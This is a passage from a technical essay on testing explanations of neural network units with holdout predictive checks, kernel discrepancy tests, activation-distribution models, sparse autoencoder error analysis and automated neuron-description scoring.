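Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2023), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, take this approach. They split the data into $y^{\text{obs}}$, which they use for fitting, and $y^{\text{new}}$, which they hold out. For a statistic $d$, which they call a diagnostic, the holdout p-value is

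$$p_{\text{hpc}} = P\big(d(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge d(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big),$$

where $y^{\text{rep}}$ is data simulated from the posterior predictive distribution given $y^{\text{obs}}$. The statistic may also depend on the parameters, for example when it measures how far the data lie from the values the model expects. The algorithm is short:

1. Fit the model to $y^{\text{obs}}$.
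2. Draw parameter values $\theta_r$ from the posterior, and use them to simulate a dataset $y^{\text{rep}}_r$.
3. Compute $d(y^{\text{rep}}_r, \theta_r)$ and $d(y^{\text{new}}, \theta_r)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $R$ times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated value is larger than the real one.

The same fit serves for as many statistics as the researcher likes, whereas the partial posterior check requires a new calculation for each.

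Moran and colleagues prove that the holdout p-value is calibrated in large samples if the following conditions hold:

- The observations are independent.
- When the model is right, the statistic is approximately normal, with mean $\nu(\theta)$ and variance $\sigma^2(\theta)/n$ for $n$ observations.
- The mean $\nu(\theta)$ changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The posterior approaches a normal distribution of the standard width, centred within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true parameters.

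Splitting the data helps because the simulated statistic then varies as much as the real statistic does around its predicted mean. In both the posterior predictive check and the holdout check, the simulated statistic has a scaled variance of $\sigma^2 + \Omega$, which combines ordinary sampling variation with uncertainty about the parameters. With held-out data, the gap between the real statistic and its predicted mean has the same variance, because the errors in the two halves are independent and their variances add. When the same data are used to fit and check the model, the errors partly cancel, and the gap has a variance of only $\sigma^2 - \Omega$. The fraction in the result from Robins and colleagues comes from this mismatch.

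A holdout check of the year unit would therefore test a different claim from the check with fixed probabilities. Researchers who estimated a rate of 0.85 from one set of 200 years would expect about 170 active years in another 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A new count of 165 would pass, even though it would be strong evidence against a rate of 0.95.

### A Gaussian model of Cauchy data

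To compare the checks, Moran and colleagues use a model in which $n$ data points come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetric with a single peak but produces extreme values so often that the average of a million draws varies as much as a single draw. The checks use the average, $\bar y$, as their statistic.

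If $\mu$ has a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the posterior predictive p-value is

$$p_{\text{ppc}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\rho_n)(\bar y^{\text{obs}} - \mu_0)}{\sqrt{(1+\rho_n)\,\sigma^2/n}}\right), \qquad \rho_n = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the numerator shrinks like $1/n$ and the denominator only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the fraction goes to 0 and the p-value goes to 0.5. This happens with both Gaussian and Cauchy data. The check only measures how close the posterior mean is to the sample average, and in large samples they are close whether or not the model is right.

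For large $n$, the holdout p-value is approximately

$$p_{\text{hpc}} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y^{\text{new}} - \bar y^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}}\right).$$

With Gaussian data, the difference between the two averages has a variance of exactly $2\sigma^2/n$, so the p-value is uniform. With Cauchy data, the spread of the difference stays the same as $n$ grows, while the standard deviation predicted by the Gaussian model shrinks. A two-sided check, which counts surprising values in either direction, therefore rejects the Gaussian model with probability tending to one. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the threshold is 5 per cent, the check rejects the model about 91 per cent of the time with 100 points in each half, and 99 per cent with 10,000.

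An alternative to holding out data is to compute the p-value on all the data and correct it afterwards. Robins and colleagues propose simulating many datasets from the fitted model, computing a posterior predictive p-value for each, and seeing where the real p-value falls among them. In their large-sample theory, this restores both calibration and the power lost against small departures from the model. But the correction only helps if the original p-value is informative. In the Cauchy example it is not, because it is near 0.5 for both kinds of data. Moran and colleagues show that the corrected p-value is uniform in both cases, so a test at the 5 per cent level would reject the Gaussian model of Cauchy data only 5 per cent of the time. The same is true of another correction, which simulates from the prior.

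The average is a poor statistic here, and they acknowledge that the posterior predictive check would have caught the problem if it had used another statistic, such as the largest value. But they argue that researchers can't always tell in advance which statistics the fit has made useless for the check.

### Overfitting

The holdout check is also useful when a model has enough parameters to fit the noise in its data. Moran and colleagues simulated 50 observations, each depending on 100 input variables. Five of the true coefficients were 3.5, and the other 95 were drawn from a standard normal distribution. They then fitted a ridge regression, which gives the coefficients a normal prior with variance $c$ that pulls the estimates towards zero. Increasing $c$ weakens this pull and lets the model overfit. Their test statistic was the average squared error relative to the model's predicted variance.

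Over 100 simulated datasets, the posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5 for every value of $c$, and neither recalibrated version detected the overfitting. The holdout p-value was approximately uniform when $c$ was small and close to 0 when $c$ was large. The prior predictive check also rejected the overfitted models, but only at larger values of $c$. The calibration theorem doesn't cover this statistic, so the evidence that the holdout check is calibrated here comes from the simulations.

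The holdout check detects some kinds of failure better than others. On 100,000 *New York Times* articles, it began to reject a model that sorts words into topics once the model had more than 200 topics, while the posterior predictive check never rejected it, even at 1,000. But the holdout check did not reject the model when it had very few topics. A model that is too simple can pass if its predictions are so spread out that the real data do not look extreme. This is a concern for interpretability because a vague explanation can pass in the same way.

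Splitting the data also has drawbacks. It leaves less data for both fitting and checking, the p-value depends on how the researcher happened to split the data, and the researcher can't use a statistic that requires all the observations together. An earlier version of the method tried to reduce the dependence on the split by keeping the fit fixed and averaging the p-value over many held-out samples, but Li and Huggins found that it was not calibrated. For a correct Gaussian model with the mean as the statistic, the averaged p-value falls below 0.05 only 0.2 per cent of the time.

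### One split or many

Li and Huggins independently developed the same check, which they call a single split predictive check, and studied when it fails to reject a wrong model. If even the best-fitting version of the model predicts the wrong average for the statistic, the probability that the check rejects it tends to one as the amount of data grows. If the model gets that average right and only the spread wrong, more data may not help the check detect the error.

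In their Gaussian example with the sample average as the statistic, the probability of rejection at the 5 per cent level approaches $2\Phi(-1.96/\rho)$ as the sample grows, where $\rho$ is the true standard deviation divided by the one the model assumes. If the data are twice as spread out as the model assumes, the check rejects the model only 33 per cent of the time, even with a very large sample. If they are half as spread out, it rejects the model about once in ten thousand times.

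A divided split check divides the data into $k$ parts, runs a single split check on each, and tests whether the $k$ p-values are uniform. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the p-values' cumulative distribution and the uniform one. When the model is wrong, the p-values will usually not be uniform, even if none of them is extreme on its own. For well-behaved models, the suggested $k$ is about $N^{0.49}$. With 10,000 observations, that means 91 parts of about 110 observations each, with half of each part held out.

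Li and Huggins tested these checks on counts that had the right mean but varied far more than the model allowed, again using the average as the statistic. The single check's power levelled off at about 90 per cent, while the divided check's power approached 100 per cent and the posterior predictive check's power was near zero. The divided check needs plenty of data, and Li and Huggins recommend the single check for small samples. They add that failing to detect small errors can be an advantage, since nearly every model has some.

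### Held-out data from a neural network

Interpretability researchers often label a unit by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. If the top 20 examples are all years, they call it a year unit. Those 20 examples cannot count as evidence for the label, because the researchers chose the label to fit them. They are also unrepresentative, because they exclude inputs that activate the unit weakly and years that do not activate it at all.

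Choosing which unit to study uses data as well. A researcher might search 10,000 units for a year detector using a text that contains ten years. If each unit is active on a random half of all tokens, about ten of them will be active on all ten years by chance. These units will look perfect on that text but will be active on only about half of the years in other texts. The held-out data must therefore be separate from the data used to find the unit, label it, and estimate its activation rates. If the explanation fails and the researchers revise it, they need new data to test the revision.

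A researcher with access to a language model can easily get new data by running it on another million tokens. Robins and colleagues illustrate their results with a much smaller dataset, Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements for estimating the speed of light, where holding out half would leave only 33 for fitting a model. Deciding which tokens fit the explanation may take more work than running the language model, especially if people have to judge something subtler than whether a token is a year. Very large samples also make trivial errors statistically significant, so a tiny p-value does not by itself show that an error is important.

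The million tokens are not independent observations, because tokens in the same article share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. The one-in-ten-million figure for the year unit assumed independence. Under the grouped version of the explanation, where the unit misses all the years in an article or none, the chance of missing at least 30 years is about 8 per cent if the 200 years came from 20 articles with ten each. The researchers should therefore check whether the 30 misses come from three articles or are scattered among many. It would be better to take one year from each of 200 unrelated articles, which would make independence much more plausible.

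Dependence between tokens is a less convincing explanation for the excess activations on the other tokens. The unit would have to respond to these tokens in blocks of about 50 for 240 active tokens to lie within two standard deviations of the predicted 98.

Researchers also have to decide whether to hold out tokens or whole articles. Li and Huggins discuss the same choice for grouped data in general. Holding out some observations from every group tests whether the model describes variation within the groups it was fitted to, while holding out entire groups tests whether it applies to new ones. Most explanations are supposed to apply to new text, so holding out whole articles is usually the better test. Near-identical copies of an article all need to go on the same side of the split.

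### Held-out data from other sources

New articles from the same newspaper can show that an explanation has overfitted, but they are a weak test of whether it will hold elsewhere. Researchers need inputs from a different source to test that. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results.

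In one experiment, small two-layer transformers learned to predict the type of each closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})". The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The trained networks appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was and use this to find the most recent unmatched bracket. They were almost perfect on new strings, even when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had never occurred in training. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, they were about 75 per cent accurate.

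Researchers often simplify an attention head by keeping only the directions along which its internal vectors vary most. Friedman and colleagues did this to the head in the second layer, using 1,000 training strings to find the directions, and compared the simplified network with the original. With four directions kept, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 per cent of strings with familiar patterns. The two often disagreed on unfamiliar patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. Someone who tested the simplified network only on familiar patterns, then used it to predict how the original handles unfamiliar ones, would predict failures that the original doesn't have.

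Another simplification, which forced the head to attend to a single position when it would normally spread its attention over several, erred in the opposite direction. It had almost no effect on the network's performance on familiar or unfamiliar patterns. On deeper nesting, though, the simplified network did slightly better than the original, so it would have made the original look more reliable than it was. The simplification had already passed the test on unfamiliar patterns, which suggests that testing on one kind of unfamiliar input is not enough.

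The directions that vary most are not necessarily the ones the network needs in unfamiliar cases. In the bracket networks, the simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only two directions, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until it had at least four.

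Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no discernible difference to how well they matched. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

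The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. They suggest that including unfamiliar inputs in the data used to find the directions might close some of the gap. The problem also arises in studying biological networks. The researchers mention that neuroscientists long studied the retina with simple bars and grids, so they could not have discovered that some of its neurons respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

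A failure on a new source counts against an explanation only if the source falls within the explanation's stated scope. A poor result on another newspaper would count against the year explanation, but a poor result on computer code would not.

Testing an explanation on other networks as well makes sense only if the explanation is supposed to apply to them. Friedman and colleagues cite work showing that small networks trained on modular addition can learn qualitatively different algorithms, so an explanation can be right about one network and wrong about another trained on the same task. For a claim about networks in general, each network counts as one observation, however many inputs the researchers run through it. If an explanation holds in five out of five independently trained networks, it could still fail in up to about 45 per cent of such networks, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

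## Choosing what to measure

A predictive check can detect a failure only if the failure changes the value of its statistic. Suppose the researchers test the year unit on another 200 years, 180 from 1900 or later and 20 from before. The unit is active on all 180 later years but only 10 of the earlier ones, or 190 in total. The explanation predicts the same total, so a check of the overall rate would find nothing wrong. But the explanation also predicts that the unit will be active on about 19 of the 20 earlier years. If it were right, the probability of 10 or fewer would be roughly one in a hundred million. More data with the same mix of years wouldn't reveal the problem, because the overall rate would stay at 95 per cent, so the researchers have to think of splitting the years by date.

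### Statistics that depend on hidden quantities

Researchers can count active years directly from the recorded data, but some explanations also involve quantities that they can only estimate. For example, an explanation might give each article its own activation rate because the unit responds more reliably to some styles of writing than to others. Researchers may then want to know whether the unit's responses within an article are independent given that article's rate, which they can't observe.

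*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) allows a statistic $D(y;\theta)$ to depend on the unknown quantities $\theta$ as well as on the data $y$. The procedure applies each draw of $\theta$ to both the real and the simulated data, just as the holdout check does, except that it fits and checks the model on the same data.

A common choice for $D$ is the chi-square discrepancy, which adds up squared errors relative to the variance the model expects:

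$$X^2(y;\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\big(y_i - E(y_i \mid \theta)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y_i \mid \theta)}$$

In the year example, $y_i$ would be the number of active years in article $i$. If the article contains $n_i$ years and has activation rate $\theta_i$, the expected number of active years is $n_i\theta_i$ and the variance is $n_i\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$. A total far above the number of articles would suggest that the unit still responds to the years in an article as a group.

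A test's result can depend heavily on whether researchers use the best-fitting $\theta$ or average over all the plausible ones. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 data points. With the best-fitting parameters, the chi-square statistic is 80, three standard deviations above its expected value of 50. When they average over the posterior, the reference distribution still has a mean of 50, but its standard deviation rises from 10 to 30, so the same data look unremarkable. The data are further from the best fit than expected, but the excess is small compared with the ordinary variation in 250 measurements, so it may not affect practical conclusions.

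Gelman and colleagues modelled deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64. They assumed the death rate rises with age, and rises faster at older ages. The chi-square discrepancy gave a p-value of 6.3 per cent, which is borderline. A plot of observed and simulated death rates was more informative because it showed that the model fit much worse at later ages. Between ages 61 and 63, the observed rate fell by more than half. Gelman and colleagues recommend making such plots whenever possible.

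### Common statistics and what they miss

The table lists some statistics for testing explanations of networks. For input $x_i$, $a_i$ is the unit's real activation, $\hat a_i$ is the activation the explanation predicts, and $f_i$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the network, and $\ell$ is its loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
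| --- | --- | --- |
| Log score | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x_i)$ | How probable the explanation made the real activations |
| Firing rate in subgroup $g$ | $\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} f_i$ | How often the unit is active on one kind of input |
| Tail | $\max_i a_i$, or the share of $a_i$ above a threshold | How extreme the activations get |
| Correlation between parts $a$ and $b$ | $\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$ | Whether two parts are active together |
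| Variance explained | $1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2}$ | How close the predictions are, relative to always predicting the mean |
| Loss increase | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\ell(M(x_i;\mathrm{do}(a=\hat a_i)))-\ell(M(x_i))\big]$ | How much worse the network does with predicted activations in place of real ones |

The log score uses all of the explanation's predictions but combines them into a single number. In the earlier test on 10,000 tokens, the unit was active on 170 of 200 years and on 240 of the other tokens. If the explanation were right, the log score would be about −0.059. The actual score is −0.130, about 15 standard deviations lower. This clearly counts against the explanation, but over 90 per cent of the shortfall comes from tokens that are not years, because they are far more numerous. A researcher could greatly improve the score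 by correcting the prediction for those tokens, without noticing the years on which the unit was inactive.

The log score can also miss an error in the shape of a distribution. If the explanation predicts normally distributed activations with a standard deviation of 1, the score depends only on the mean squared error. A neuron whose activations are always 1 above or 1 below the predicted mean would get the score expected if the explanation were correct, even though it never produces the value that is most likely under the explanation.

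Comparing firing rates across subgroups would reveal the problem with years before 1900. But researchers can only compare subgroups they have thought of and can label. And if they compare enough subgroups, some will look odd by chance.

Suppose the explanation predicts that activations on years are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 200 activations tests the upper tail of this distribution and should be about 6.8. If it is 15, the normal distribution is wrong, even though this one value raises the average by only 0.04. Such a value could matter if a later part of the network responds only to very strong activations, but it gives almost no information about the other 199.

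Correlations matter because researchers often explain units one at a time. Suppose two units are each active on half of all years, and the explanation treats them as independent. It then predicts that they are active together on a quarter of years. If they are never active together, the explanation gets both firing rates right but predicts a correlation of 0 when the actual correlation is −1. Pairwise correlations can likewise miss relationships among three units. If the first two units are instead independent, and a third is active when exactly one of them is and inactive otherwise, no two of the three are correlated, but any two determine the third.

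Variance explained depends mostly on the components of an activation that vary most. Suppose an activation vector has two independent components with variances of 99 and 1, and the rest of the network uses only the second. An explanation that predicts the first component perfectly and ignores the second explains 99 per cent of the variance but captures nothing the network uses. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, where variance explained improved with scale but the reconstructions became worse at preserving the network's behaviour.

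Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many sparse autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along a single direction. Each can combine two features that lean to opposite sides of that direction, so that their components perpendicular to it cancel. The features of one such autoencoder can be almost at right angles to those of another, and variance explained cannot distinguish between the two.

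The increase in loss measures the effect on behaviour. For a language model, the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an increase of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 10 per cent on average. But the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and "London" most of the rest, a replacement activation could move the probability of "London" to "banana" without changing the loss. Researchers can detect this shift by comparing the full output distributions $P$ and $Q$ before and after the replacement, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_w P(w)\log\big(P(w)/Q(w)\big)$. If the activation doesn't affect the network's output, every explanation of it gets a perfect score on both measures, so neither is useful.

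### Searching for the largest difference

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, search for a good statistic instead of choosing one in advance. They take a large class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and find the one whose average differs most between the model's distribution $p$ and the real distribution $q$. The size of this difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

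$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(E_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - E_{y \sim q}[f(y)]\big)$$

They define the class through a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The best function, which they call the witness function, then has a simple form, up to a constant factor:

$$f(x) = E_{x' \sim p}[k(x,x')] - E_{y \sim q}[k(x,y)]$$

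It is positive where the model produces too many points and negative where it produces too few. The squared MMD also has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] - 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from the model, and $y$ and $y'$ from the real distribution. Researchers can estimate all three averages from samples. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that, for suitable kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers can get a reference distribution by pooling the real and simulated points, relabeling them at random many times, and recomputing the MMD each time.

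Lloyd and Ghahramani tried this on Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements, which include two outliers. They fitted a normal distribution and simulated 1,000 values from it, and the test gave a p-value below 0.001. The witness function showed that the model had put too little probability in the centre and too much on either side. They then refitted the normal distribution without the outliers, and the p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new model explained the outliers very poorly.

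They don't regard this as a failure, because a test that could identify too many types of discrepancy would have little power. With their kernel, the test is sensitive to discrepancies that involve many points but can overlook a few extreme ones. Choosing a kernel therefore still means choosing what to measure, and a researcher who cares about rare failures needs a different statistic.

The method's main advantage is that it can point to specific examples. Lloyd and Ghahramani applied it to neural networks that generate handwritten digits. The samples looked like digits, and systematic errors were hard to spot by eye. But images near the peaks of the witness function showed that the networks consistently made certain mistakes, such as drawing a 5 when they should have drawn an 8. A researcher could use the method to look for the inputs on which an explanation's predictions are most wrong.

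An explanation usually predicts activations for given inputs, so the test has to compare pairs of inputs and activations. Lloyd and Ghahramani do this for regression models by keeping the real inputs, simulating an output for each, and comparing the simulated pairs with the real ones. For text, this requires a kernel that measures how similar two passages are, which the researcher also has to choose.

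The witness function is also unreliable in high dimensions. In a ten-dimensional example, Lloyd and Ghahramani first reduced the data to the two directions in which it varied most. Activation vectors in language models often have thousands of dimensions, and the directions in which they vary most are not always the ones the network needs, as the bracket networks showed.

Simulating extra data helps only up to a point. In a test analysed in *Universal Hypothesis Testing with Kernels* (2018), the threshold for rejecting a model is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}+1/\sqrt{n}$ for $m$ simulated and $n$ real points. Increasing $m$ from $n$ to $100n$ lowers the threshold by 45 per cent, and increasing it further hardly lowers the threshold any more.

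Kernel Stein tests need no simulated samples to compute their statistic. They use the slope of the model's log density, which for a standard normal distribution is $-x$. If $x$ has that distribution, then $E[f'(x)-x f(x)]=0$ for any well-behaved function $f$. Choosing $f(x)=x$ gives $E[x^2]=1$, which checks the variance, and other functions check other properties. The test uses a kernel to find the function for which the real data violate the equation most.

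This is convenient when a density is easy to write down but hard to sample from. But the standard version does not apply to on/off variables, and it can miss errors in the sizes of widely separated groups. If an explanation predicts that half of the activations are near 0 and half near 10, but 90 per cent are really near 0, the predicted slopes around each group are still almost the same as the actual ones.

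### A close match without an explanation

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) modelled the distribution of activations without trying to explain them. They studied two language models, Llama1B and Llama8B, which have about one and eight billion parameters. They recorded one billion activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They then trained diffusion models on these vectors. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data and can generate new examples from pure noise.

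They compared real and generated activations using the Fréchet distance. For distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the usual formula is

$$\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

| Compared with real activations | Llama1B | Llama8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
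| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The first row is nonzero because the samples are finite. The diffusion models did better than the sparse autoencoders even though they started from noise, while the autoencoders only had to reconstruct real activations. The size of the advantage varies between networks. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) divides each distance by the distance between real samples to compare networks. On that scale, the diffusion model scores 2.4 and the autoencoder 9.0 for Llama1B, but for Llama8B the scores are 2.3 and 2.7.

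The Fréchet distance also misses some differences between distributions, because it uses only their means and covariances. For example, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is at distance 0 from the distribution of a unit whose activation is always −1 or +1 with equal probability.

Luo and colleagues also measured the loss increase, using Llama8B. Inserting the diffusion model's output raised the loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for the sparse autoencoder. These results are not fully comparable because the diffusion model received an equal mix of the real activation and noise, while the autoencoder received the real activation but had to represent it with a few active features.

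A model can therefore match a network's activations closely and explain nothing about them. The best diffusion model for Llama1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the network, and would itself need to be interpreted. The sparse autoencoder matches the activations less well, but researchers can label its features and test what each one does. If they chose the model with the smallest discrepancy, they would choose the one that explains less. The diffusion model is more useful as a benchmark, since it shows that a much closer match is possible.

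Luo and colleagues see their diffusion model as a tool for interpretability because its internal units track recognisable concepts. They measured this as the probability that a unit is more active on a random example of a concept than on a random non-example. Over 113 tasks on Llama1B, the best units averaged 0.84, compared with 0.70 for sparse autoencoder features. Hinjos and Urcelay found a similar advantage in networks that model proteins. In the smaller of their two networks, the diffusion model's best unit outperformed the best sparse autoencoder feature for 104 of 110 concepts. But for 94 of those 104, a combination of up to 20 sparse autoencoder features did just as well. They conclude that the diffusion model mostly concentrates information that the sparse autoencoder spreads over several features.

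### Patterns in what sparse autoencoders leave out

The error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions is not pure noise, since a linear formula can predict much of it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how predictable this error is for autoencoders trained on three language models. They fitted linear regressions from the original activations to the errors, using 150,000 activations, and tested them on 97,000 others. The regressions explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. Regressions predicted the squared length of the error better, typically explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variance, though less in the first and last few layers.

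The error is computed from the activation, so some function must predict it perfectly, but it is informative that a linear function does so well. If an autoencoder simply ignored some directions, a linear function could predict its error exactly, and Engels and colleagues think the autoencoders are mostly failing to learn large sets of directions. The reconstructions are also about 10 per cent shorter than the real activations. If this shrinkage were the main reason, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual figure is about 0.5.

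The size of the errors also varies by token. Larger autoencoders mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an explanation that assigns every token the same error variance will underestimate the variance on some tokens and overestimate it on others.

The nonlinear part of the error, which the linear regression can't predict, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the autoencoders got wider, when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error from one autoencoder. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder could learn. Both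 parts still raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

These errors raise the loss more than noise in arbitrary directions does, but not more than changes along directions in which activations really vary. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Wes Gurnee, who found that inserting a reconstruction raises the loss more than a random error of the same length does. In two follow-up studies, the effect disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. Both results count against treating the error as noise that is equally likely to point in any direction.

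The error also varies with the kind of input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors and need more features to describe. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses the constraints that optimality places on patterns in an autoencoder's error, and finds that autoencoders trained on web text violate them when applied to computer code. The clearest violations came from features that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web text. Comparing errors across types of input could reveal this, but a single figure for variance explained on web text would not.

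### Statistics written by language models

Choosing statistics takes expertise and imagination. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) delegates part of the job to a language model. Given a description of the dataset and the code of a statistical model, the language model writes Python functions, each of which computes a statistic that might expose a flaw. The system computes each statistic on real and simulated data to get a p-value. It then applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Without the correction, 24 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have about a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

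Many of the proposed statistics compare subgroups. For data on radon levels in houses, one statistic compared the spread of basement measurements with the spread of first-floor measurements. Such comparisons revealed discrepancies that did not appear in the overall figures. In experiments with known flaws, the system detected more flaws than a standard check of the mean and variance did at the same false alarm rate, which stayed close to the chosen threshold.

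Calculating p-values is an important safeguard. After adding irrelevant variables to the data, Li and colleagues also asked a language model to criticise a radon model directly. When a second language model revised the radon model in response, it often added every available variable. Of 20 criticisms from CriticAL, five were statistically significant, and four of those correctly identified the missing variable, the floor where radon was measured. On real datasets, revisions based on CriticAL's criticisms had better log scores than the original human-written model on data points left out of the fit, by more than two standard errors, 82 per cent of the time.

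Li and colleagues tested the system only on Bayesian statistical models, but all it needs is a symbolic description of a model and data simulated from it. An explanation of a neural network, written in predictive form, could supply both. For the year unit, a language model might suggest comparing years in dates with years in book titles, or early mentions in an article with later ones.

CriticAL's language model writes the statistics without access to the data or the predictions of the model being tested, so it can't tailor them to chance patterns in the test data. But it also missed an obvious flaw in one case, where a model predicted negative values for a quantity that is never negative. To avoid such mistakes, researchers could show the language model a separate set of examples while keeping the final test data hidden.

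## Testing descriptions of single neurons and features

The simplest explanations to test are short descriptions of when a single neuron or sparse autoencoder feature is active. The researchers who described the year unit turned their description into predictions by hand. That would take far too long for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in most tests a second language model reads the description and makes the predictions.

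### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
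2. GPT-4 reads the description and an excerpt without its activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the description's score.

The second step turns a vague description into specific predictions, so the score depends partly on how GPT-4 interprets the description. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves unclear whether olive oil counts. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since predictions that are all ten times too small can still have a correlation of 1 with the real activations.

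Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter score from the same project. It puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measures how much the output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x;\,a=\hat a),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x;\,a=\bar a),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the network's normal output on text $x$, $\hat a$ is the simulated activation and $\bar a$ is the neuron's mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The score is 1 if substituting the simulated activations leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as substituting the mean does. The score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable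 proxy. They also found that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

Only about 1,700 of the descriptions, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8, by Huang and colleagues' count. In its summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority scored poorly and that the method worked less well on larger networks. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

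### Scoring on the strongest examples

GPT-4 wrote each description from the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most strongly. The test that produced the scores of at least 0.8 used ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. The researchers included strong examples because most neurons are rarely active, and a handful of random excerpts might contain no activations.

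But this choice favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every year and 0 on everything else, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "numbers". Each excerpt has 60 tokens. The five strong excerpts contain two years each and no other numbers, and the five random ones contain three other numbers in total and no years. The description is right about all ten years and wrong about three of the other 590 tokens, so it scores 0.87. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text with 100 years and 900 other numbers, the same description of the same neuron would score 0.31.

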